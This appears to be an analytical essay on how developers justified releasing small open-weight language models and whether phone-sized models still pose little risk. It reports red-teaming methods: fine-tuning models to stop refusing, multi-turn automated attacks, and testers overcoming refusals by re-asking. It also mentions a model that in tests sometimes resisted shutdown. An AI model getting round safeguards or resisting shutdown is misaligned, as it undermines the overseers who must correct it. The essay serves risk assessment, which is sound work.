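In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that used machine learning. Of these, 41% did not protect their models at all. The researchers extracted models from 66% of the apps that did, using methods they called unsophisticated. Most of the extracted models were commercial ones for jobs such as recognising faces or reading bank cards. The percentages don't apply directly to language models, because the study came before these were common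 on phones and because Apple or Google may protect a system model better than the average app maker does.

Extraction weakens the safety case for keeping on-device weights closed, because only one person needs to copy a model and post it online. But extraction doesn't provide the benefits of open release, since a clinic or start-up can't lawfully build on a stolen copy. If extraction is easy, keeping the weights closed restricts honest developers more than dishonest ones, who will ignore the licence.

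A scammer would have little reason to bother with Nano 4, since Gemma 4 is free to download. Keeping Nano 4 closed therefore probably helps Google control its product more than it protects the public.

### Which benefits need both?

| Benefit | Needs local use? | Needs open weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider can't read prompts | Yes, unless a confidential cloud service works as designed | No |
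| Works without a connection | Yes | No |
| Short replies start sooner | Usually | No |
| No fee for each request | Yes | No |
| Anyone can study the model's internals | No | Yes |
| Anyone can fine-tune it without asking | No | Yes |
| Nobody can withdraw or change a user's copy | No, since the copy can be on a rented server | Yes, or a contract that guarantees it |
| Offline use on devices the platform owner leaves out | Yes | Usually, though an app maker could license a closed model |
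| Private, offline use for purposes the platform owner forbids | Yes | Usually, for the same reason |

Only the last two rows give on-device reasons for open release. The gains they describe are real, as with the homework helper in the village, but narrower than a general promise of privacy and speed. They also depend on some good open model being available, not on every new one being open. Since Gemma 4 E2B is already free to download, the next open model of that size adds only what it does better. Developers who judge a release by its marginal risk should also judge it by its marginal benefit.

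## How did the companies argue that release was safe?

A developer can't take back weights that people have downloaded, so most companies publish some account of why they think a release is acceptable. The companies promoted on-device use in their announcements but defended the releases on other grounds. In the safety arguments below, no company claims that the benefits of private, fast, offline use justify a little extra misuse.

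They used four arguments, often in combination:

| Argument | What the company claims | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | The release may do some harm, but it will do more good | An honest estimate of both |
| Little added risk | People can already do the same harm with other models | Which other models count |
| Too weak to matter | The model can't give serious help with anything catastrophic | Tests of this model or of a stronger one |
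| Responsibility passed to developers | Whoever builds a product with the model must make it safe | Developers who are willing and able to do so |

A model can add little to existing risk and still be dangerous, so a claim about marginal risk doesn't by itself show that a model is safe. Privacy and speed could matter only to the claim that benefits outweigh risks, because the other three arguments don't involve benefits.

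### The leaked Google memo

Before Google had released any Gemma model, one of its employees made a blunt version of the "little added risk" argument in an internal memo titled *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*. The research firm SemiAnalysis published the leaked memo in May 2023, noting that it gave the employee's opinion, not Google's position. Bloomberg later identified the employee as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer.

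Sernau argued that outside developers were overtaking Google and OpenAI. Many of these developers were building on LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights had leaked that March. He listed problems that Google still considered open but they had already dealt with. One was running a language model on a phone, which people were doing on a Pixel 6 at five tokens per second. Another was responsible release, which he described as "obviated" rather than solved. He wrote that whole websites already offered image models with no restrictions, and that text models were not far behind.

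He used the phone as evidence of how fast outsiders were moving, not as a reason to release anything, and he didn't connect it to the point about responsible release. He did recommend that Google publish the weights of small versions of its language models and accept some loss of control. Google released Gemma nine months later, though the timing doesn't show that the memo influenced the decision.

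Sernau treated the question of responsible release as settled because unrestricted models existed. This goes further than a normal argument about marginal risk, since he did not compare what any two models could do. Unrestricted image models are also weak evidence of how much harm a text model might add.

### Benefits outweigh risks

Of the companies, Google weighed benefits against risks most fully, when it released the first Gemma models in February 2024. In the technical report, *Gemma*, the Gemma Team acknowledged that openness must be balanced against the risk of giving people tools to cause harm, including through deepfakes, disinformation and illegal material. It also admitted that Google could not stop bad actors from fine-tuning the models, whatever the terms of use said, and that an open release lacks the filters that protect users of a hosted model.

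The team's conclusion has four steps:

1. People already have access to larger, more capable systems.
2. Releasing Gemma will therefore have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio".
3. The models are useful for research, auditing and building products.
4. The benefit to the AI community therefore outweighs the risks.

The team included wider access in this weighing, but only in the sense of lower barriers for developers. It didn't mention user privacy or speed. "Downstream product development" could include a product that runs on a phone, but the team didn't mention one here.

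Privacy comes up only as the risk that a model could repeat personal information from its training data, which is a separate issue from keeping a user's messages on the phone. To test this, the team took 10,000 documents from each training source, gave the models the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether they reproduced the next 50. The models repeated some personal data but nothing that Google's detection tool classed as highly sensitive.

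In the first step, the team didn't specify which larger systems it meant. In early 2024 the most capable ones ran only on company servers, with filters and monitoring, so their existence wouldn't show that an unfiltered model adds no risk. Larger open models are a better comparison, and Meta's Llama 2 70B had been available to download since July 2023. On that basis the claim looks reasonable, particularly for the smaller Gemma. Gemma 2B scored 42.3% on the MMLU exam questions, below Llama 2 7B at 45.3%. Gemma 7B scored 64.3%, slightly above Mistral 7B at 62.5%, and led by more on school mathematics problems, with 46.4% against 35.4%.

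Google's team concluded that the benefits of release outweighed the harms, but it was less certain about the harms than this suggests. It called the release irreversible, and wrote that the harms from open models "are not yet well defined" and that no established framework existed for evaluating them. Without a clear definition of the harms, it is hard to be confident that the benefits outweigh them. The team responded that Google might take more care as models became more capable, by testing them for longer, releasing them in stages or finding other ways to give access.

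In a Google blog post on the day of the release, Bertucio and King wrote that the company had held Gemma to "a higher bar" than its closed models when evaluating the risk of abuse, because fewer mitigations are available for open models. The evaluations covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and whether a model could copy itself without human help. Google was right to set a stricter standard for an open model, since a closed one has other defences if its safety training fails. But the technical report gives results only for topics such as toxicity, bias and truthfulness, so outsiders can't tell how strict the standard was or by what margin Gemma met it.

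The published results were mixed. On about 400 prompts testing basic safety, human raters preferred an updated Gemma 2B to Mistral 7B 48.5% of the time, preferred Mistral 28.3% and called the rest a tie. On a bias test where the model should recognise that a question doesn't contain enough information to answer, Gemma 2B, which Google recommended for devices, scored 59.0%, compared with 86.1% for Gemma 7B and 97.5% for Mistral.

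Bertucio and King also wrote that Google had considered "what access was needed to support these use cases", meaning research, innovation and wider availability of AI. This is close to the question of whether the benefits require open weights. They didn't say what Google had concluded, beyond the decision to release.

Mark Zuckerberg made a broader argument from benefits in an essay he published the day Meta released Muse Glimmer. He disputed the idea that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power", according to Griffin and Wagner in *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision*. On this view, keeping the best AI in a few companies' hands is itself dangerous, so open release is a safety measure. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay came out days after a Meta model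 had hacked another company.

Spreading power can reduce one danger while increasing another, because a release that helps a small company compete also helps a criminal. The argument for spreading power also fits the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 better than Muse Glimmer, since giving away a model that runs on a gaming PC hardly changes the balance of power.

Zuckerberg also announced that Meta's independent board can approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This could make later safety arguments more credible, because for all the releases discussed here, the company that wanted to publish the model also decided what counted as safe enough.

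### Little added risk

Google repeated its "negligible effect" judgement for Gemma 2 in mid-2024, this time comparing the release specifically with larger open models. It also said it had received no reports of malicious use of Gemma, which is weak evidence because Google can't monitor local use.

OpenAI tried to measure the added risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It reasoned that attackers would fine-tune the model, and that OpenAI could not add safeguards or revoke access after release. So it imitated an attacker by training gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to stop refusing requests, and by training it further on biology and cybersecurity.

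The altered gpt-oss-120b did not reach the "High" level of capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close to the altered model.

OpenAI offered much stronger evidence than Google did for Gemma, because it tested the model in the state an attacker would want. OpenAI also had outside experts review the method. It tested the larger model, which should give an upper limit on the risk from gpt-oss-20b, the model it recommended for on-device use. Its safety assessment did not consider the benefits of running that model locally.

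Meta compared Muse Glimmer with other open models in August 2026. The comparison started from Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers catastrophic risks from cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. The framework has three risk levels. A model is "moderate or lower" if it could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified, "high" if deploying it could, and "critical" in more serious cases, such as when continuing to develop it could contribute substantially even without deployment.

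To assess chemical and biological risks, Meta ran several tests of Muse Glimmer's scientific knowledge and ability to solve laboratory problems. The table also includes scores for Muse Spark, the stronger model that Meta used to train Glimmer, from Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026). VCT covers practical virology, WMDP covers knowledge relevant to weapons, and ProtocolQA covers laboratory procedures. Higher scores mean more capability and therefore more potential for misuse.

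| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% | 54.4% |
| HPCT | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 55.7% |
| VCT | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% | 49.7% |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% | 87.3% |

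Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer is about as capable as other models of its size and less capable than larger open ones, so it is "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". The scores support this. Kimi K3, a much larger open model from China, scored higher than Muse Glimmer on all six tests, and Gemma 4 31B scored higher on four.

These comparisons don't show that Muse Glimmer is safe in absolute terms, because the models it was compared with may themselves be dangerous. Meta judged that Muse Spark would probably be "high" risk for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards. Kimi K3 beat Muse Spark on three of the six tests and lost on the other three. If Meta was right about Muse Spark, a model about as capable was already free to download, and Glimmer being weaker than Kimi K3 shows only that it adds little risk.

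Meta's framework uses a stricter baseline than this comparison. Under the framework, an event counts as a catastrophic outcome only if it is impossible today with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". By that standard, a rival's release of a similar model doesn't make a dangerous model acceptable. Meta also ran a second set of tests on Muse Glimmer that fits this approach better, examining the practical obstacles that stop real attackers. It reported a rating of moderate or lower but gave no scores in the model card.

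### Too weak to matter

If a powerful model gives attackers no serious help, a weaker version of it shouldn't either. Developers of small models often rely on this reasoning because it saves them from repeating expensive tests on every model size.

Meta relied on tests of larger models to argue that Llama 3.2 1B and 3B were safe to release. Its model card described the two as "smaller and less capable derivatives of Llama 3.1". Meta had tested whether the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 helped people plan attacks with chemical or biological weapons, and it decided that these tests also covered the 1B and 3B models. It reached the same conclusion about cyberattacks, after studying whether the 405B model made people better or faster at hacking and whether the model could carry out a ransomware attack on its own as an agent.

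The card describes the tests but doesn't give their results. Meta reported those in its July 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, which include Llama 3.1. It found no significant improvement in people's performance in either area. For that kind of danger, it is sound to extend these results to the small models, because Llama 3.2 3B has less than a hundredth of the parameters of the 405B model, and it is hard to think of a step in making a weapon where the smaller model would give better advice.

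This argument works less well for other harms. A small model may comply with harmful requests more often, even if it is less capable of carrying them out, and Meta warned in the same card that systems built on small models will have a "different alignment profile". Tests of what the 405B model can do therefore don't show how reliably the 1B model refuses. Small models are also cheaper to run, which matters for harms such as spam.

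Google made this reasoning a general rule for Gemma 3 in March 2025. In the launch post, Farabet and Warkentin described "tailoring testing intensity to model capabilities" and explained that thorough tests of more capable models often inform Google's judgement of less capable ones. The Gemma 3 technical report described a streamlined set of evaluations, with in-depth tests of dangerous capabilities only for models that might carry a heightened risk.

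Google made one such exception for Gemma 3, which was better at science and mathematics than earlier versions. The company used closed-ended questions to test the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and found it to be low. This was a sensible use of the rule, since an improvement in a relevant skill led to an extra test. But such questions measure what a model knows before anyone alters it. OpenAI's method of training a model for harm before testing it would have revealed more about what an attacker could get from Gemma 3.

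Google's rule is to test models in proportion to their capability, which increasingly differs from testing them in proportion to their size. The phone model Gemma 4 E2B roughly matches the much larger Gemma 3 27B in capability, so under this rule it needs at least as much testing as that model received, even though it fits on a phone.

This kind of inference is most open to question in the case of Muse Glimmer. Meta put the model outside the framework's definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. The company assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it moderate or lower in all three areas. Only the chemical and biological rating came from tests of Muse Glimmer. Meta inferred the ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from Muse Spark's identical ratings, reasoning that Glimmer is broadly weaker.

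Meta probably couldn't make the same argument about chemical and biological risks. A stronger model's rating can safely be applied to a weaker one only if that rating didn't depend on safeguards the weaker one lacks. Muse Spark reached an acceptable level for these risks only after Meta added safeguards, including refusals, detection of persistent misuse and monitoring of suspicious users over time. Meta can't monitor people who run Muse Glimmer themselves.

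The cyber rating partly fails that condition. Meta based Muse Spark's rating mainly on its limited ability. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench test on the first try, compared with 93.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it completed none of the ten scenarios in a harder test. That part of the argument also applies to Muse Glimmer. But Meta also cited how reliably Muse Spark refuses harmful requests and its own monitoring for misuse, which it called "an additional compensating control", and it can't count on either once the weights are public.

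Meta's definition of cyber risk also includes large-scale scams. On a test of social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or information), Muse Spark scored 57.3, ahead of the three open models Meta compared it with. The fact that a model is weaker than Muse Spark is therefore less reassuring for scams than for hacking. The model card gives no social engineering score for Muse Glimmer.

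The risk of losing control of a model depends on how it tends to behave as well as on what it can do. Muse Spark received its rating because it lacked the combination of tendencies and abilities needed for loss of control. In controlled tests it sometimes acted to preserve itself or resist being shut down, though Meta considered this within acceptable limits. A weaker model is less able to evade its overseers, but it won't necessarily behave better, and Meta built Muse Glimmer to work independently for long periods.

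For frontier models, Meta sets stricter requirements for open releases than for closed ones. The company says it will assume that attackers can retrain the model, and will train the model on dangerous subjects to estimate how capable it could become in them. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss. Muse Glimmer's model card describes no such training, and Meta's framework didn't strictly require any because the company classed the model as below the frontier.

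In the launch announcement, as reproduced by IT-Online, Meta said that it had evaluated Muse Glimmer under the framework's standards and "assessed [it] for open-weight release across all relevant categories". A reader would probably not realize from this that the model was formally outside the framework or that Meta had inferred two of the three ratings. When Meta introduced the framework, it promised to apply the same standards to its frontier models whether they were open or closed, but that promise doesn't cover models that the company places below the frontier.

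The ratings are plausible for a model of Muse Glimmer's ability, but the case for them would be stronger if Meta had published cyber tests of Muse Glimmer itself with its refusals removed.

### Responsibility passed to developers

Microsoft published a good deal of safety testing for Phi-3-mini but no explanation of why the results justified releasing the weights. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report*, the company trained the model on examples of helpful and harmless answers, then had an internal red team look for weaknesses by trying to provoke bad behaviour. Microsoft made new training data from the team's findings and repeated the process, which significantly reduced the rate of harmful responses.

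Microsoft then compared Phi-3-mini with other open models on its own benchmark. GPT-4 played the user in multi-turn conversations, and Microsoft scored the models' replies from 0 to 7 for severity of harm. "Any harm" in the table means a severity of 1 or more, and "moderate harm" is used here for 3 or more. The last row instead uses a scale from 0, for answers fully supported by the given text, to 4, for unsupported ones. Lower is better in every row.

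| What the test looks for | Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to third parties, any harm | 24.0% | 56.2% | 38.3% | 37.3% |
| Continuing harmful text, moderate harm | 0.7% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Summarising harmful text, moderate harm | 10.0% | 22.3% | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| Tricks to get round safety training, any harm | 12.3% | 15.6% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
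| Unsupported answers, average score | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

Phi-3-mini did better than Mistral 7B on every measure and about as well as the other two overall, despite being roughly half their size. It still gave a harmful reply to about one in eight attempts to trick it. Microsoft designed and ran the benchmark, so the comparison may favour a model trained with the same categories of harm in mind.

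These tests measure how the model behaves with its safety training in place. Microsoft's results for Phi-3.5-Vision, a 4.2-billion-parameter relative that also accepts images, give a rough idea later in the same report of how much depends on that training. On one public safety test, scored from 0 to 10, the model got 9.10 with the training and 4.66 without it. Anyone who has the weights can try to undo the training, so good scores on such tests are a better argument for using a model in a product than for publishing its weights.

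In the *Phi-3 Technical Report*, Microsoft listed Phi-3-mini's remaining problems, including false statements, bias and inappropriate content. It wrote that "significant work" was still needed and that people using the model should evaluate it for their own purposes. The report does not argue that the model added little risk because open models of similar ability already existed, or that a private assistant on a phone was worth some risk.

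Meta was more explicit about dividing responsibility for Llama 3.2. It said it would train the model to handle "a standard set of harms", after which developers are "in the driver's seat" and must tailor safety to their own products. It also said that language models are not meant to run on their own and that it expects developers to add safeguards, some of which it provides. Meta gave similar advice for Muse Glimmer, and made anyone who deploys that model where under-18s may use it responsible for assessing the risks to those users.

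This division makes sense because a homework helper and a tool for writing crime novels need different limits, and Meta can't know in advance which one a developer is building. The same reasoning applies to large models on servers. But the division only protects against accidents and careless design, because someone who downloads a model to run a scam won't install a filter that blocks scams.

The argument also assumes that a developer stands between the model and the user. But many people download open models straight into a program such as LM Studio and chat with them. If a fifteen-year-old does this, there is no developer to follow Meta's advice and tailor the model's safety for them.

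### Where on-device use comes in

The table lists the arguments for each release. "None" in the last column means that on-device use plays no part in the company's safety case, even if it featured in the company's marketing.

| Release | Main safety arguments | Evidence published | Role of on-device use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (February 2024) | Little added risk; benefits outweigh risks | Tests of toxicity, bias and memorised data; no results for weapons or hacking | None |
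| Phi-3-mini (April 2024) | Responsibility passed to developers; no stated case for opening the weights | Red-teaming and harm benchmarks | None |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B (September 2024) | Too weak to matter; responsibility passed to developers | Tests of much larger Llama 3.1 models | A reason for lighter safeguards |
| Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Too weak to matter | Knowledge questions about weapons-related hazards | None |
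| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Too weak to matter; little added risk | Tests of a version trained for misuse | None |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Too weak to matter; little added risk; responsibility passed to developers | Chemical and biological tests; other ratings inferred | A privacy measure in training |

For Llama 3.2, on-device use made the safety problem harder. In a passage headed "Constrained Environments", Meta said it expected the 1B and 3B models to run on hardware such as phones, and recommended "lighter system safeguards" for them, probably because of limited memory. Meta's standard guard model at the time, which checks prompts and replies for harmful content, had 8 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the 3B model it would be checking. Meta suggested a 1-billion-parameter guard instead, and told developers to make sure the result was safe enough for their purpose.

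So Meta's reason for accepting weaker protection was the same feature it advertised as a benefit to users. A light guard is better than none and may be enough for a weak model. But readers can't tell from the passage how much protection a developer gives up, and they would need to know that to weigh privacy against safety.

Muse Glimmer is the only one of these releases for which the developer presented local processing as a safety measure. Meta listed its training against oversharing as a mitigation, and that training also taught the model to prefer "local-first execution", which presumably means doing a task on the device when it can. This protects users' own information but does nothing to stop people from using the model to harm others, and Meta didn't claim that it did.

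The companies did not discuss privacy or speed when they argued that release was safe, because they had little reason to work out what on-device use was worth. A release that adds almost no risk needs almost no benefit to justify it. The safety case for these models therefore depends on the claim that they are too weak, or too much like existing models, to make a difference. If that claim stopped being true for a model that fits on a phone, its developer would have to show that the benefits of local use outweighed the harm. No company has yet published such an argument for any of these releases.

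## Does a model that fits on a phone still pose little risk?

Developers have defended small open models mainly by arguing that the models are too weak to do serious harm and that people who want to do harm already have something better. The first argument was easy to accept in 2024 but has become harder to defend. The second still holds for most small models, but it depends on what other developers have already released, so it does little to show whether the total risk is acceptable.

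### What now fits on a device

In April 2024, Microsoft said that Phi-3-mini, which ran on a phone, came close to GPT-3.5 on exam questions. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, give an idea of the progress since then. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Date | Device it fits on at about 4 bits | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | October 2023 | Laptop | 18.0% |
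| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | Computer with a 24 GB graphics card | 42.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | April 2026 | Phone | 43.4% |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Computer with a 24 GB graphics card | 83.5% |

The best score in the table for a model that fits on a 24 GB graphics card nearly doubled in 17 months. The figures come from different testers, so small differences mean little. The Mistral score is from Epoch AI, a research group. In August 2025, it estimated that a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

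Small models still have clear limits. On the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, Meta lists scores of 22.0% for Muse Glimmer, 23.1% for Qwen3.6-27B and 23.6% for Gemma4-31B. But if the lag Epoch AI estimated still holds, a small model can be well behind today's flagship models and still do what worried people about the flagships of a year earlier.

### A 27-billion-parameter model on an iPhone

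Gemma 4 E2B was designed for phones. Bonsai 27B started as Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba that takes up about 54 GB at 16 bits per weight. PrismML, a company founded by Caltech researchers, compressed it and released two versions in July 2026. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a 3.9 GB version for phones, which stores each weight as either −1 or +1, and a 5.9 GB version for laptops, which also allows 0.

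Groups of weights share a scale factor, as in Meta's 4-bit Llama models. PrismML says the phone version averages 1.125 bits per weight, which implies one 16-bit factor for every 128 weights (1 + 16 ÷ 128).

PrismML tested all three models on 15 benchmarks, with reasoning turned on:

| Skill | Original, 54 GB | Laptop version, 5.9 GB | Phone version, 3.9 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
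| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Using tools | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Images | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| Average of the 15 tests | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

PrismML says the phone version keeps 90% of the original's performance, which is correct as a ratio of their average scores. But the original's average is 15 points short of perfect and the phone version's is 24 points short. In every category, the shortfall grows by about half to three-quarters. PrismML also wrote that tool calling stays "within a few points of full precision", but the phone version scored 14 points lower than the original.

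That drop also matters for misuse. A program that carries out a cyberattack has to use tools correctly many times in a row, so this compression would hinder it more than it would hinder someone who only wants answers to questions. None of the 15 benchmarks tests knowledge of chemical or biological hazards, or whether the compressed model still refuses harmful requests.

Even so, this is a large gain for a phone. According to The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model*, a conventionally compressed version of the same Qwen model scored 72.7 at 9.4 GB, so the phone version scored higher with less than half the memory.

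The model is harder to use than its file size suggests. PrismML says an iPhone with 12 GB of memory lets a single app use only about 6 GB. If a phone with 8 GB offered the same proportion, an app would get about 4 GB, and the weights alone would nearly fill that. The iPhone 17 Pro Max generated about 11 tokens per second and used 1% of its battery for every 672 tokens. At those rates, 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take about seven and a half minutes and 7% of the battery, and in the test the chip began to slow down after a little over five minutes. Memory is also a problem for the laptop version, because the files PrismML actually shipped were 7.2 GB or 8.49 GB, depending on the software, which is too much for a laptop with 8 GB.

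These limits will probably ease as phones improve, but the original developer still won't control where an open model ends up. Another company moved Alibaba's model from a powerful computer to a phone, and PrismML plans to compress Google's Gemma models next. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's size at release to limit which devices will run it.

### What the biology and chemistry scores show

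Meta's case for Muse Glimmer relied partly on tests of scientific knowledge. Three of these tests, developed by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, cover practical laboratory problems in molecular biology (MBCT), virology (VCT), and work with dangerous human pathogens (HPCT). The table compares the scores on the Muse Glimmer card with those Meta published in April 2026 for older and larger models.

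| Model | Type | MBCT | VCT | HPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | Open, fits on one graphics card | 41.5% | 37.0% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open, fits on one graphics card | 45.9% | 33.7% | 48.7% |
| Gemma4-31B | Open, fits on one graphics card | 50.6% | 43.5% | 54.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open, much larger | 41.2% | 26.1% | 44.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open, much larger | 45.1% | 41.6% | 53.8% |
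| Kimi K3 | Open, much larger | 58.9% | 48.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 48.0% | 46.9% | 64.3% |
| Muse Spark | Closed when tested | 54.4% | 49.7% | 55.7% |

Kimi K3 outscored all three small models, as Meta pointed out, but all three beat Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's large open model from 2025. Gemma4-31B also beat Kimi K2.5 on every test, though by only 0.2 points on HPCT, and it came within 2 to 6 points of Muse Spark, which Meta rated "high" risk before adding safeguards. These scores don't prove that Gemma4-31B deserves the same rating, since Meta also considered other evidence, but they make small size a weak reason to assume that a model contains little knowledge.

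The small models also answer questions on some of these subjects better than many specialists. On WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, they scored 84.8% to 86.5% in biology and 74.8% to 80.5% in chemistry. Meta cites an expert score of about 60% on a subset of the questions. It also describes WMDP as largely saturated, meaning most leading models score so high that the test barely distinguishes between them.

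High scores still don't show that a model would help someone build a weapon. Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than noticing an unexpected problem in a laboratory, and an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practice. Meta's second set of tests covers such "bottlenecks", including how to acquire and produce a chemical agent. In April, Meta published results for Muse Spark and three open models that it did not name:

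| Bottleneck | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

These tests distinguish between models far better than WMDP does, so the scores that Muse Glimmer's card leaves out would be more useful than the ones it gives.

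A score also describes the model as the developer tested it, and an attacker can alter an open model after release. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its Muse Spark assessment because it assumed that users would not have the weights, but users of any open model do have them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment of an open model has to include malicious fine-tuning.

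An uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model, would give more direct evidence. Meta published benchmark scores for Muse Glimmer but no uplift study.

### Is something stronger already available?

When a developer argues that people already have access to stronger systems, it matters whether those systems are open, because a closed model is not equivalent to a downloaded one with the same scores. Muse Spark had strong biology scores, but in Meta's tests the public version refused 98.0% of hazardous biology requests and 99.4% of requests about chemical agents. The model's own training was less reliable against persistent attacks. When Meta tested it without the public service's added safeguards, automated attackers that adapted over several messages got it to break Meta's general content rules 44.6% of the time. Meta can look for such attacks on its own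 servers, but nobody can do that for a copy running on a stranger's laptop.

The usual reply is that comparable open models exist too, and the evidence for this is strong. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the most capable open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar gap for hacking. It tested models on 70 separate tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the best open model it tested, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

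Safeguards did little to hinder the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI overcame this by asking again a few times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that in tests by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 set a new high for open models but was well behind the leading US ones, and that it helped develop exploits without refusing.

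None of these models is small. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* lists the model at 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights would take about 1,400 GB at 4 bits, about 83 times as much as the smaller version of Muse Glimmer. Most people would have to use it through a rented server, but this can be cheap. According to AISI, one long attempt at the simulated attacks costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can run a large open model for hours for about a dollar has little reason to use a weaker one on a phone.

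Reports of attackers using open models don't necessarily concern small ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attackers were using cheap open models. That is evidence that open weights are being misused, but "cheap" could easily describe a large model with a low price per token. To link small models to the attacks, investigators would have to identify which models the attackers used.

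A small model does give an attacker one advantage over a rented server, the same privacy that everyone else gets. The server company has a payment record and may keep logs, while a model on a gaming PC leaves evidence only on that PC. For a criminal who cares about secrecy, the right comparison is therefore with other models that fit on the same computer, not with Kimi K3. Muse Glimmer's biology scores are broadly in line with those of two such models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, so Meta's claim that it added little risk in this area still holds under the stricter comparison.

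A model that fits on a phone is not too weak to cause harms that need little skill, such as scams. PrismML reports that its phone version of Bonsai generates up to 163 tokens per second on an RTX 5090 graphics card. At that rate, one gaming PC could write about 70,000 scam messages of 200 tokens in a day. The better defence of releasing such a model openly is that older small models could already do this.

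### When each release justifies the next

If an equally dangerous model is already free to download, withholding another one protects almost nobody. This is a sound argument for a single release, but when many developers use it one after another, the total risk can keep growing even if each release adds only a little. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that this gradual increase could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology.

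Meta's virology scores show how the standard can change with the model chosen for comparison. A hypothetical new model that scores 45% on VCT would be a big step up from Llama 4 Maverick at 26.1%, a small step up from Kimi K2.5 at 41.6%, and no improvement on Kimi K3 at 48.0%. The help it could give would be the same in all three cases.

Measuring each model's risk against the other models available can hide the risk that models of similar ability add together. Gemma4-31B, Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Glimmer all fit on one graphics card. If any one of them disappeared, the other two would remain, so each seems to add almost no risk. But if all three disappeared, people looking for a capable local model would have noticeably worse options.

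In safety documents, developers have already defended open releases by comparing the new model with other open models. Google compared Gemma 2 with larger open models in 2024, and OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with existing ones in 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Meta then compared Muse Glimmer with Kimi K3 in 2026. However, OpenAI and Meta also tested their models against fixed risk levels, so these comparisons were not their only reason for releasing them.

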